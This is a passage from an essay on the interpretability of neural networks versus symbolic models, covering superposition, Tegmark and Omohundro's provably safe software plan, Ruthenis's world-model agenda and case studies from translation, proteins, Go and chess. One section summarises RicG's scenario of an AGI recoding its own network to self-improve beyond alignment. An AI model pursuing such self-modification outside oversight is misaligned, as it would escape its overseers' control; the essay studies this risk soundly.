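Wentworth thought that interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, as researchers try to do when they look for a unit in a neural network that responds to trees. Checking a node labelled "tree" in a probability model requires ignoring the label and finding out what the node actually tracks, and Wentworth saw no reason why this should be easier. He even suggested that people are lucky that deep learning is ahead, because a unit without a name at least doesn't give anyone false confidence.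 Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Human(Socrates).

In a small model, though, a label can be meaningful. An engineer who connects the "rain" variable to a rain gauge knows what the variable stands for. Wentworth's argument applies best to the inner variables of a large model that learned its own structure. One reader of Wentworth's essay objected on roughly these grounds, saying that people call logic and probability models readable because people write them by hand, so the essay had really compared hand-built systems with learned ones. Another response to the essay was that a fair comparison has to be between systems that can do the same job. A logic system could in principle solve any problem that deep learning can, but not if a person has to code the whole structure by hand. The system would have to generate most of its structure itself, so nobody would have chosen the names.

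Another reader thought Wentworth's title went too far. Suppose a probability model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000. The probability model is obviously more readable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the probability model may still be more readable in some technical sense, but nobody can read either. Better notation reduces the number of parameters by a factor of 1,000 in both cases, so a reduction that is decisive for a small problem can be almost useless for a large one.

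A probabilistic programming researcher argued that large models can be readable, citing the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which computes how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no one person understands all of any of these systems, but people can read and change their parts. A sceptic replied that he was worried instead about a learned model of the whole world, from tire colours to tricks for solving equations, which would be perhaps a billion times more complicated than the small program-learning systems built so far.

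The examples show that a large program can stay readable when its programmers have a theory of the subject. But RenderMan contains the laws of light and leaves film-makers to describe every scene, and Unity leaves the world of each game to the game's makers. In both cases, a short theory covers the physics and someone else supplies the long list of particulars, which a language model also needs.

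### A billion concepts in a known format

Byrnes's dilemma does not rule out a program that learns its own concepts but stores them in a format its designers know. Several readers thought Yudkowsky had wanted this kind of program. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that if researchers found a neural network carrying out a standard method of probabilistic inference on a huge diagram, everyone would call it great progress, even if the diagram remained a mystery. Designers who built the system as a diagram would, on this argument, have made that progress from the start. Wentworth thought this was a decent argument and at least partly accepted it.

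A person who has never seen the labels can tell from the second listing above that G4 depends directly on only G2 and G3. If she deletes the arrow from G3 to G4, she knows that G3 can no longer affect G5. She could also write a short program to list everything that affects G5, and it would work just as well on a diagram with a billion nodes. Answers like these are much harder to get from a network in which nearly every unit in a layer connects to nearly every unit in the next.

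She still wouldn't know that G4 means "wet". To find out, she would have to pour water on the sidewalk and see which variable changed. Researchers do much the same with neural networks. For a billion nodes she would need to automate this, and some nodes might not correspond to any English word. The sceptic asked how anyone would label the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics, or those Martin Luther King Jr. used to write a speech.

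A known format would let people trace influences and restrict what the system can do, even if many of its concepts stayed obscure. This would be an advantage over today's networks, though a much smaller one than supporters of the bridge view promise.

### Sutton's second lesson

Richard Sutton would expect a format like this to hold the learner back. People usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) for the historical pattern of scaled-up search and learning overtaking hand-built knowledge, but Sutton also drew a second lesson, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. He argued that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity, and that building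 in what they have already discovered makes it harder to see how discovery works.

This is the most extreme form of the world-complexity view, and the history in the essay doesn't fully support it. Deep search beat chess programs built on human understanding of the game, and in a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. These cases show that the knowledge people built in was less useful than more computation. They don't show that no compact description of speech exists, because people might have built in the wrong knowledge, or too little of it.

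Sutton's own account of computer vision includes an exception, since he says that modern networks have discarded older ideas about edges and cylinders but keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. On the digit grid, a detector that looks at a 3 × 3 patch can sit in nine positions. It needs nine weights with convolution, but would need 81 if each position had its own set. The positions can share weights because a shape stays the same when it moves. Researchers built this simple fact about space and symmetry into networks because it helps learning at any scale.

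A format for concepts might last, as convolution has, or be discarded, as generalised cylinders were. Sutton's history makes being discarded more likely, since researchers proposed many ways to organise knowledge and few survived.

### Superposition

Without constraints on format, gradient descent produces representations that are hard to read. The commenter who blamed superposition for part of this difficulty also complained of illusions and "confused and janky representations", and 1a3orn admitted that his essay had said too little about such concrete problems.

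The individual units of a network often do not stand for single features of the input, such as the colour red or a curve that faces left. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks to find out why. Networks can store more features than they have units, as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. This extra capacity comes with some interference between features.

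An essay for general readers, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, illustrates this with two units that represent five concepts, among them "dog", "apple" and "heart". Each concept is a particular combination of values of the two units, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. Suppose the arrows all have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To read how strongly a concept is present, the network measures how far the current state points along that concept's arrow. When only "dog" is on, the readings are:

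| Concept | Reading |
|---|---|
| dog | 1 |
| each of its two neighbours | cos 72° ≈ 0.31 |
| each of the two farther concepts | cos 144° ≈ −0.81 |

The network can ignore the 0.31, since 1 is clearly the largest. But if "dog" and "heart" are both on and "apple" lies between them, "apple" reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" each read only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The network therefore detects "apple", even though only "dog" and "heart" are present.

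Whether this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If the five concepts occur independently and each is present half the time, two or more are present in about 81 per cent of cases and the scheme is useless. If each is present one time in a hundred, this falls to about one case in a thousand. Most concepts are rare in most texts, so the trade-off is usually worthwhile for a large language model.

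A unit can also respond to several concepts without superposition. Two units have room for two concepts, but if the network stores one as "both units up" and the other as "first up, second down", each unit responds to both concepts even though the concepts don't interfere with each other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this case from superposition, and cites a study of a small language model whose units each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. Someone who knew which directions to look along could separate the concepts completely in the case without superposition, but not in the case with it, because there are then more concepts than the units can keep fully apart.

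A rewrite could remove this crowding by giving each concept its own place, but it would be bigger. The example would need five variables instead of the network's two units. *Toy Models of Superposition* also showed that small networks can compute absolute values while their features are in superposition, and proposed that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. If that is right, each piece of a language model rewritten without superposition would be easier to read, but there would be many more pieces.

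Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a 2024 update from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and might have put scale next. The problem of scale is that even if researchers can break a very large model into understandable pieces, they still have to get from the pieces to an understanding of the model. Giving each concept its own place would solve superposition but not scale, which is the problem the world-complexity view predicts. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the idea of fully understanding a model hadn't really worked out, because there were all kinds of complexities and messiness.

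### When symbols hide the idea

Symbolic notation can scatter an idea as badly as a network does. Minsky gave an example from logic. Write AB for "A and B", and let "v" mean "or". The expression

AB v AC v AD v BC v BD v CD

is true when at least two of the four letters are true. No single term contains the idea of "at least two", and a reader has to notice the pattern to recover it.

Expressing "at least 13 of the 25 squares have ink" in this notation takes a term for every possible set of 13 squares, or 5,200,300 terms. A single network unit can test the same condition if each weight is 1 and the threshold is 12.5. Here the numbers are far easier to read than the symbols, and the English phrase is as easy to read as the numbers.

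This is a problem for the claim that changing the notation gains little. All three versions have the same subject matter, but one is millions of times longer than the others. Minsky thought the middle level gets lost, meaning the concepts larger than a single weight or term but smaller than the whole system. Networks can lose these concepts by spreading knowledge too widely, and logic can do so by dividing it too finely. He also suspected that a network would stop learning beyond a certain complexity unless it could "crystallize" its knowledge into clear concepts. Networks have since grown enormously and kept improving, though he allowed that the limit might be far off.

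### Written search, learned judgement

Both views can be right about different parts of the same system. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combines a tree search, which examines possible future moves, with a neural network that estimates how promising a position is.

A simplified version shows how they differ. Suppose the program is choosing between moves A and B, and its opponent has two good replies to each. The network gives the program these chances of winning after each reply:

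| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Move B | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The program assumes that its opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program. Move A is therefore worth 0.48 and move B is worth 0.51, so it plays B. Anyone can check this reasoning. But the only explanation available for why the second reply to A leaves a 0.48 chance and not 0.58 is the network's weights, which reflect a huge number of past games. Kulveit concluded that AlphaGo could explain part of its reasoning, but not the most important part.

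Kulveit was writing mainly about people, whose expert judgement he thought worked much like AlphaGo's network, and he warned against pressing them too hard for reasons. A programmer could easily modify AlphaGo to find a few lines of play that happen to agree with the network's judgement. A spectator might find those lines persuasive but learn almost nothing from them about where the judgement came from. If AlphaGo spent much more of its computing time on search and used its network less, it would play worse. Kulveit preferred people to admit that they are relying on intuition and to describe its record, such as how much experience it comes from and how often it has been right.

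His warning applies to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Nanda, in the interview with Wiblin, was amazed that systems people had feared as black boxes "just think in English". He saw real reason to expect those thoughts to be informative, though he called the situation very fragile. The written steps are explicit, like AlphaGo's search, but the network still chooses each one, and it could also produce a good argument for a conclusion it had reached another way.

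The division between the written part and the learned part can change. People managed to express some judgement of this kind as rules in the hand-coded chess programs that networks later replaced. The owner of a chess program today has to decide how much playing strength to give up for rules she can read.

Minsky expected large systems to be mixtures for a more general reason. He thought that someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" forms a picture of the scene, a sense of how it feels to hand something over, a script for how giving usually goes, and guesses about what Mary and Jack want. No single format suits all of these, and a mind with several can switch when one fails. He also thought that the parts of a mind mostly have no access to each other's contents, so each relies on rough models based on what the other parts seem to do. In the terms used here, these models are surrogates,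 and he thought they had to be useful but not necessarily correct. He accepted that opaque methods are sometimes reasonable, because a decision that one can make by adding up the evidence is often not worth analysing.

Some commenters on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* expected a system's knowledge of the world to stay complicated, but thought the part that chooses actions could be simple enough to read. 1a3orn supported training the two parts separately, although he doubted that designers could divide a system very far. Today's language models have no such division, since the same weights hold what the model knows and how it decides. Even in a divided system, a readable goal such as "keep people safe" would have to refer to people and safety as the learned part represents them. If that representation differs slightly from what the designers meant, reading the goal may not tell them what the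 system will do.

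## The view that a capable system could write out its own knowledge

People have not managed to recode a large network by hand, but some researchers expect AI systems to do it. A model that programs better than most programmers might also be good at writing down what it or another model has learned. The bridge view would then no longer depend on people working out what networks do, because they would only have to read or check the resulting programs.

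### Train a network, run something else

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro built a safety plan on this idea. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed that people should train powerful networks but generally not deploy them. The plan has five steps:

1. Someone trains a network until it does a task well, which means that it has found useful algorithms and knowledge.
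2. People write a formal specification of what the finished software must do, and an AI system helps them notice what they have left out.
3. An AI system turns what the network learned into ordinary code.
4. An AI system also writes a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and secure hardware runs only code that passes.

Suppose a network has learned to add whole numbers from examples with up to three digits. It might do perfectly on a test and still fail on longer numbers. If an AI system extracts an addition program from it, people can write the specification in one line:

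$$x+0=x,\qquad x+(y+1)=(x+y)+1$$

These two equations determine the sum of any two whole numbers, because counting up from 0 by ones reaches every $y$. A proof that the program satisfies them covers every sum, including those nobody has tried.

Proofs about large programs are very laborious for people, and even the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over this work because finding a proof is a search problem and checking one is easy. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. Splitting a proof also makes the search much smaller. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol is 0 or 1, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. If someone can name a halfway point, the computer can search for two 20-symbol proofs instead, which leaves only about 2.1 million candidates.

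The bridge view depends most on the extraction in step 3. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that networks owe their power to how they learn, not how they run. Gradient descent can improve weights in small steps, but nothing similar works for ordinary code. There are about $10^{198}$ ways to fill 100 characters from the 95 that can appear in plain English text, and changing one character of a working program usually breaks it without showing what to try next. But gradients aren't needed after training. Tegmark and Omohundro saw a trained network as just one way to organise a parallel computation, and they didn't expect verified software to perform worse in its place.

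A program that lists GPT-3's weights as constants is conventional software, but it would be as hard to verify as the network. The plan therefore requires a cleaner algorithm behind the weights, and the fact that networks are no longer learning when they run is no reason to think there is one. Tegmark and Omohundro did point out that older methods beat networks at basic tasks such as interpolation (estimating values between known points) in a few dimensions, but people already have a good theory of interpolation.

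### Asking the network or reading its weights

Tegmark and Omohundro described two ways to do the extraction, one of which is to have an AI system write the code itself, as language models already do for programmers. They compared this to human scientists, whose brains are also black boxes but who can still write down how objects move under gravity. Humans are the only species that does this fairly well, though, so Tegmark and Omohundro cautioned that a machine might need to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human ability across most tasks, before it could convert all its knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late to start making it safe.

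The comparison with gravity is weaker than it looks, because physicists built a new theory of motion rather than writing out what their brains already knew. People caught balls for thousands of years before Galileo, and he found the law of falling bodies by timing balls on ramps, not by examining how he caught things. Many people still expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down, although it keeps moving forward. A model that did what the physicists did would write a new program without writing out its own knowledge.

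The other way is to give a different AI system full access to the trained network and have it work out the algorithm the network learned. This is automated mechanistic interpretability, and it has an advantage over studying brains because the investigator can see every unit and connection. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested a benchmark that uses a known algorithm, such as Quicksort, to produce pairs of unsorted and sorted lists, and then trains a network on them. The investigating system would have to recover the sorting method the network found, which might not be Quicksort.

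They called the field's progress remarkable and thought AI could bring another revolution in it. Two years later, Neel Nanda said that fully understanding a model hadn't really worked out, which suggests that they were too optimistic about the pace. His remark doesn't rule out their longer-term hope, because they expected much more capable systems to take over the work.

### Cats, people and the extractable share

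Tegmark later conjectured, in a short talk called *Provably Safe AI*, that the extractable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. He said that cats can't code, whereas people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into Python. By this reasoning, a system close to superintelligence should be very good at analysing what it knows and exporting it as verified software.

The talk is undated, but Tegmark referred to a very recent paper on vericoding, in which an AI system writes both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. The paper reported success rates between 27 and 82 per cent, depending on the programming language. It came out in September 2025, so Tegmark probably spoke late that year. To illustrate how he wanted people to use AI, he imagined that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space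 station. People would ask Bengio to code the algorithm, and then they would verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

A larger model could write out more of its knowledge as code than a smaller one, but a smaller share of the total. Suppose one model holds 100 pieces of knowledge and can write code for 20 of them, while a larger model holds 1,000 and can write code for 100. The larger model can write out five times as much, but the share drops from 20 per cent to 10. Something like this may happen to people who become experts. A chess beginner knows little apart from the rules and can state them all. A grandmaster can state far more, but much of what she has gained is judgement that she can't put into rules.

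Besides being more intelligent than cats, people also have language, writing and thousands of years of other people's theories. Someone who writes a program to compute a satellite's orbit relies mostly on Newton's work, and an equally clever person 20,000 years ago could not have written it. Comparing only two species can't separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of these other differences.

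A direct test would need several models of increasing ability and a fixed set of tasks. Each model would do the tasks itself and then write a program for each one. The extractable share would be the program's score divided by the model's own score. If the conjecture is right, this share should rise with ability. The tasks would have to include some with no published method, such as artificial worlds with hidden rules, because a model that writes a sorting routine may only be repeating textbooks. The test would also have to limit program length, or a model could pass by printing out a set of weights.

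The result would probably depend on the task. If the share rose for the artificial worlds but stayed low for recognising faces or judging a paragraph of prose, the conjecture would hold for domains with short rules but not for those that led people to use neural networks.

### Compressing the world into Python

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed building a process that outputs a readable world-model directly, so that no extraction is needed. By a world-model he means a store of knowledge about how things are and how they behave, with no goal-seeking agent built on top. He hopes reading it will be like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

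Ruthenis's method is compression. Suppose 100 thermometers hang in one room and each reading takes 10 bits to store, for a total of 1,000 bits. Because the readings are nearly the same, a program can store the room's temperature once in 10 bits and each thermometer's small error in 3 bits, for a total of 310 bits. To save this space, the program needs a variable for the room's temperature, which a person would also use to explain the readings. Once this variable is known, one thermometer's reading gives no more information about the others. Ruthenis thinks the whole universe has this kind of structure at every level, from molecules to cells to economies, so a powerful enough compressor would rediscover the concepts that make the universe easy to understand.

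A neural network may also find such concepts, but nobody knows how to decode them. Ruthenis would therefore measure description length in a language that people can read, such as Python. If Python were clumsy for describing the universe, the compressor would first define a better language, and that definition would count towards the total length. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps, because every weight in a neural network would add to the length. A reader could pick any term, follow its definition back to plain Python, and then work forwards again.

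Ruthenis cites the human mind as evidence that this is possible. People can hold only a few things in working memory, yet they understand complicated systems by breaking them into parts and treating each part as a unit. He concludes that the world must break up into steps that are each simple given the earlier ones. He accepts that symbolic learning failed, and attributes the failure to the difficulty of searching through symbolic structures. The process he proposes could use any search method, provided that its output was symbolic.

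This argument has gaps. Short programs are often hard to read, as in code golf, a contest to solve a problem in as few characters as possible. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes that practical adjustments will fix it. Simple steps can also add up to something obscure. If the definition of "jealousy" took 4,000 steps, a reader could approve each one and still not notice that together they described jealousy. Ruthenis also argues that a readable language would add only a fixed amount of computation, because any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other. But that limits only how much longer the program gets, not how long it takes to find.

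Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The compressor has to learn high-level concepts from low-level data, recognise a known concept when it appears in different data, and sort raw data into sets that suit this kind of learning. These problems depend on each other, since the compressor can't learn a concept without collecting examples of it, and can't recognise the examples without knowing some concepts. Ruthenis considered the theory of the first problem well developed but had not yet formalised the second, and he said in *Synthesizing Standalone World Models Part 3* that he had not done much work on the third. His optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years.

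Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematics of prediction, thought this very unlikely to succeed. He said it seemed to require a major revolution in program induction (the automatic search for programs that fit data), or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis replied that any ambitious project sounds impossible when described in the terms of the wrong field, just as someone before cars might have said that travelling at 120 km/h required a revolution in horse-breeding. Wyeth answered that program-induction researchers had been using neural methods and hierarchical concepts for years, so he couldn't see what comparable new approach Ruthenis had. He asked whether the theory of natural abstractions, on which the agenda relies, had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis offered to explain his reasons privately, because he thought it might be unwise to publish them. That may be sensible if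 the method is dangerous, but it leaves Wyeth's objection without a public answer.

Steven Byrnes objected to leaving out the agent. There is effectively no limit to what one could learn about the world, and he thought only a system that wants something can decide which facts are worth having. Someone who cared about wrinkly shirts, for example, could discover more about them than any human has ever known, including whether the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on what the sheep ate. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data, and that a world-model need not store every possible idea in advance. Most people have never thought about a triangular lightbulb, but they can imagine one by combining concepts they already have. If choosing what to combine takes an agent, he said, the human operator could do it. This keeps the world-model readable, but the operator then has to do the part of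 the thinking that nobody knows how to write down.

Another commenter brought up Shane Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is complex too, and people use it without holding it all in their heads. Another critic denied that people can read their own knowledge as well as Ruthenis claimed, especially experienced people in their own fields. He guessed, with huge uncertainty, that if a world-model from a future GPT-10 were one people understood as well as their own, it would be only about as useful as GPT-6.

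### The same possibility as a danger

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that a machine would convert networks into code, but the pseudonymous LessWrong writer RicG feared that one would. In *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), RicG imagined an AGI that studies its own network, writes down the algorithms it finds there and runs them in place of some or all of the weights. The AGI could then improve its code directly, without expensive training runs. RicG was responding to OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to interpret the units of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

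RicG listed the assumptions behind this scenario. Four of them bear on whether recoding would work and be worth doing:

- Networks can be converted into algorithms.
- Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.
- The extracted algorithms would run efficiently on hardware that exists or soon will.
- Intelligence can go far beyond what deep learning alone could reach.

RicG's remaining assumptions concern the danger: that a system's abilities would spread to new situations further than its good behaviour, that self-improvement in code could keep accelerating, that understanding one AGI might teach people little about how to align it, and that powerful AGIs would be widespread before anyone had solved interpretability or alignment. The scenario did not require converting the whole network. If one part handled aesthetic taste, for example, that part could stay a network.

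RicG thought the assumption about hardware might be the weakest, because graphics chips are very good at multiplying matrices. These chips are fast when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and much slower when a program has to keep choosing between branches. So a correct recoding could be shorter than the network and still take longer to run. This is also a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that replacing a network would not reduce performance.

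A commenter doubted that a network could study itself. He thought that if a network uses superposition to simulate a larger one, understanding it would take a still larger network, and so on without end. RicG replied that researchers already interpret networks piece by piece. That seems right, since a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can translate its own source without processing all of it at once. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of scale that Chris Olah described, which is how to put the pieces together.

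### Is arithmetic a special case?

RicG offered three reasons to think networks can become algorithms. One was an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2. They then worked out the network's method, a roundabout calculation with waves. Anyone who understood what the network was computing could replace all its matrices with about three lines of machine instructions.

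RicG also assumed that some ordinary algorithm can predict text as well as a network can, and inferred that a conversion must be possible. But two programs can do the same job even if there is no practical way to convert one into the other. RicG's last reason was that a network is only a mathematical function, so one could approximate it with a polynomial and drop the terms that contribute least. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. A polynomial that allows products of up to three inputs has 3,276 terms for the 25 squares of the digit grid and about 168 million for 1,000 inputs. Perhaps most of them would be negligible, but someone would still have to explain the rest.

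Seth Herd, who had worked on neural networks and human cognition for a couple of decades, objected that arithmetic is one end of a spectrum. He agreed that brains do arithmetic very wastefully. But he thought networks were quite efficient for perception and for planning in varied surroundings, and would not shrink to short algorithms, because these tasks depend on a huge number of associations between meanings. For example, he was fairly sure that people plan by a kind of tree search. The search is simple to write in code, but it is only powerful because large networks estimate which branches are worth following, much as AlphaGo's network evaluates positions.

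Herd also objected that code doesn't keep learning. An adding program never has to improve, because people know exactly how arithmetic works, but a system that solves new problems has to keep improving. RicG replied that the post was about what a network has learned, not how it learns. In that case an owner could recode the learned content but would have to keep a learning system running alongside it, and 1a3orn's question about unfamiliar domains would arise again.

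RicG argued better than Herd on whether judgement must stay in a network. RicG said that if people knew exactly how GPT-4 turns a mathematical theorem into a poem, that skill would be as closed as arithmetic. RicG also argued that evolution never made bones out of steel because there is no gradual path from bone to steel, and that gradient descent may miss good algorithms for the same reason. When RicG asked for any non-trivial algorithm that works best inside a network, Herd gave none and admitted that he had not justified his claims. He pointed instead to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and arithmetic are easy for computers and hard for people, while vision and walking are the reverse.

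Neither RicG nor Herd proved much. RicG conceded that nothing hard-coced came close even to GPT-2, and took this as a sign that people had barely explored the possibilities. That is hard to reconcile with the decades people spent writing language programs by hand, including Cyc. Herd's spectrum fits this history better. But the people who wrote those programs had no trained network to study, so their results can't show what a capable machine would find if it had one.

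### Whether a better learner would leave a more readable model

Johannes Mayer, another AI safety researcher, hopes to make learned knowledge more readable by understanding the learner. In *Goal*, he proposed that people design the algorithms of intelligence themselves instead of letting gradient descent produce them. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the world-model would change. When Byrnes raised his dilemma about tires, Mayer accepted that his own program would have to learn such facts from data.

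Mayer said that even a giant store of unnamed entities, which Byrnes expected, would be a big improvement on today's networks. He also thought designers could make the store more readable without knowing what was in it. C programmers avoid the "goto" command, which jumps to another place in the program, because code without it is easier to follow. This rule works equally well for tax software and games. Mayer hoped to find similar rules for world-models and build them into the learner.

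He again used modular arithmetic to show how much the form matters. A faithful Python translation of the network's method, including its use of waves, is harder to understand than the obvious program. This is a good argument against the view that all notations are equally opaque. It also shows that a faithful reproduction of a network's algorithm may be less useful to a reader than a new program that ignores how the network works.

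Byrnes answered that the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters, and that no AGI could do any real-world task under that condition. He proposed a more realistic comparison between two image classifiers, a network with 100 million weights and a program with 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. He agreed that the Python would be less inscrutable, but not by a huge amount. Reading it would take nearly five years at a pace that would get through Cyc's rules in 28 years.

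Byrnes made up these figures to illustrate his point, and the argument depends on them. With 5,000 lines and sensible names, Mayer would clearly be right. Mayer suggested that some readable image classifiers, though worse than networks, might take at most hundreds of lines, but he admitted he hadn't looked into them much. Byrnes replied that this was certainly wrong for anything like human vision, because people easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, and even one line per kind would make the program far longer.

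Mayer also had in mind programs that rewrite code to make it easier for people to understand without changing what it does. Byrnes thought the result would be less inscrutable than the original but still inscrutable. He added that machine learning already combines readable algorithms with an unreadable store of knowledge, and he did not expect the format of that store to reveal the distinctions people care about most, such as the difference between advising someone and manipulating them.

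## Did networks win because theory was missing?

According to the bridge view, people turned to neural networks because they lacked theory. If so, networks should have done best where people knew least, and should not have caught on where a good theory existed. Comparing fields with different amounts of theory can test this. Translators had hardly any theory they could program. Biochemists knew the physics of proteins but had no practical way to derive a protein's shape from it. Go and chess have complete rules, and meteorologists have had the main equations of the atmosphere for more than a century. Networks have taken the lead in all of these fields, although they don't lead on every measure in weather forecasting.

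### Machine translation

In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English with 250 words and six grammar rules. Larger systems followed, but grammar rarely determines which word to choose. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that nobody could supply all the everyday knowledge this choice requires. His example, a sentence about a box in a pen, was nearly the same as the one Lenat later used to argue for Cyc. Rule-based systems such as Systran became useful for rough drafts after their developers spent decades adding dictionary entries and exceptions.

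Statistical programs overtook these systems before neural networks did. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to translate French with the help of the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. For a French sentence $f$, their program looked for the English sentence $e$ that maximises

$$P(e)\times P(f\mid e)$$

$P(e)$ is how likely the sentence is in English, which the program estimated by counting short runs of words. $P(f\mid e)$ is how likely the French is as a translation of it, which the program estimated from which French and English words tend to appear in matching sentences. For "la maison bleue", the candidates "the blue house" and "the house blue" match the French words equally well. But if the first is a thousand times more common in English, the program scores it a thousand times higher, without needing a rule about where adjectives go.

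Later versions used phrase tables with millions of entries, such as "maison bleue", "blue house", 0.7. The tables were symbolic, since anyone could read or correct an entry, but they contained even less linguistic theory than the rules they replaced.

Google began to replace its phrase-based translation system with a neural network in 2016. In its tests, bilingual raters scored translations from English to French on a scale of 0 to 6. The phrase-based system averaged 4.93, the network 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the network closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. The test sentences were simple and isolated, which probably raised both programs' scores. Systran also moved to neural networks that year. Neither rules nor phrase tables have regained the lead for languages with plenty of translated text.

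This history fits the bridge view well, because people lacked a theory of translation that they could write into a program. What happened afterwards is less encouraging, because developers could read phrase tables for more than a decade and nobody got a theory of translation from reading them.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it could refold by itself. The sequence of amino acids must therefore determine the shape, at least for proteins like this one. Physicists also know how atoms attract and repel one another, so in principle a computer could work out the shape from the sequence.

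In practice, nobody could do this for most proteins. A simulation moves each atom a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats. With steps of two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes 500 billion steps. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research reported that its purpose-built supercomputer had folded 12 small proteins this way. None had more than 80 amino acids, while many human proteins have several hundred.

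Searching for the final shape directly is also hard. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, shapes to compare. Programs such as Rosetta reduced the search by joining short fragments taken from known proteins and looking for combinations with low energy. They did well on some small proteins but were unreliable on large ones.

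In CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. In the hardest category, the best team's median score was only about 40 in 2016. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 in that category and 92.4 across all categories.

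AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. It starts from the sequences of related proteins in other species. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one. If a mutation reverses one of the charges, the contact becomes unstable unless a second mutation reverses the other. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. Researchers had already used this idea with explicit statistics. AlphaFold 2 combines it with patterns learned from about 170,000 known structures and outputs the position of each atom.

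So the network outperformed physical simulations partly by using evidence that they don't need. It predicts the chain's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules, and DeepMind reported that it beat physics-based tools at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. No explicit method has regained the lead in predicting structures, though biochemists still use simulations to study how proteins move. Before AlphaFold, biochemists already had the underlying theory but lacked a practical method.

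### Go

The rules of Go fit on a page, and they are enough to define the best move in any position. In principle, a computer could find that move by searching every continuation to the end of the game. But Go has about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions, so no computer can finish the search. A program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead.

In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough estimate of who is winning, but in Go the stones are all alike, and nobody found a comparable formula. From 2006, Go programs estimated a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. They reached the level of strong amateurs without any theory of what makes a position good.

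An early version of AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind rated it at 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 per cent. No program with a hand-written evaluation has since come close to that strength. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated at 3,055. Combining it with a search that people can read therefore added more than 2,000 points, which supports Kulveit's division between written search and learned judgement.

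### Chess and Stockfish

People did much better at writing rules for judging chess positions. Deep Blue's makers wrote most of its evaluation function by hand, and it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs were stronger than people long before they used neural networks.

Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers maintain, is a clean test because it replaced its evaluation but kept its search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* says the old evaluation computed a value from chess concepts that experts had written into the code. In a simplified version, an extra pawn might be worth 1.0, the opponent's exposed king 0.4 and a badly placed knight −0.3, for a total of 1.1. The volunteers tuned such numbers by having versions of the program play thousands of games against each other, so the hand-written theory also came partly from trial and error.

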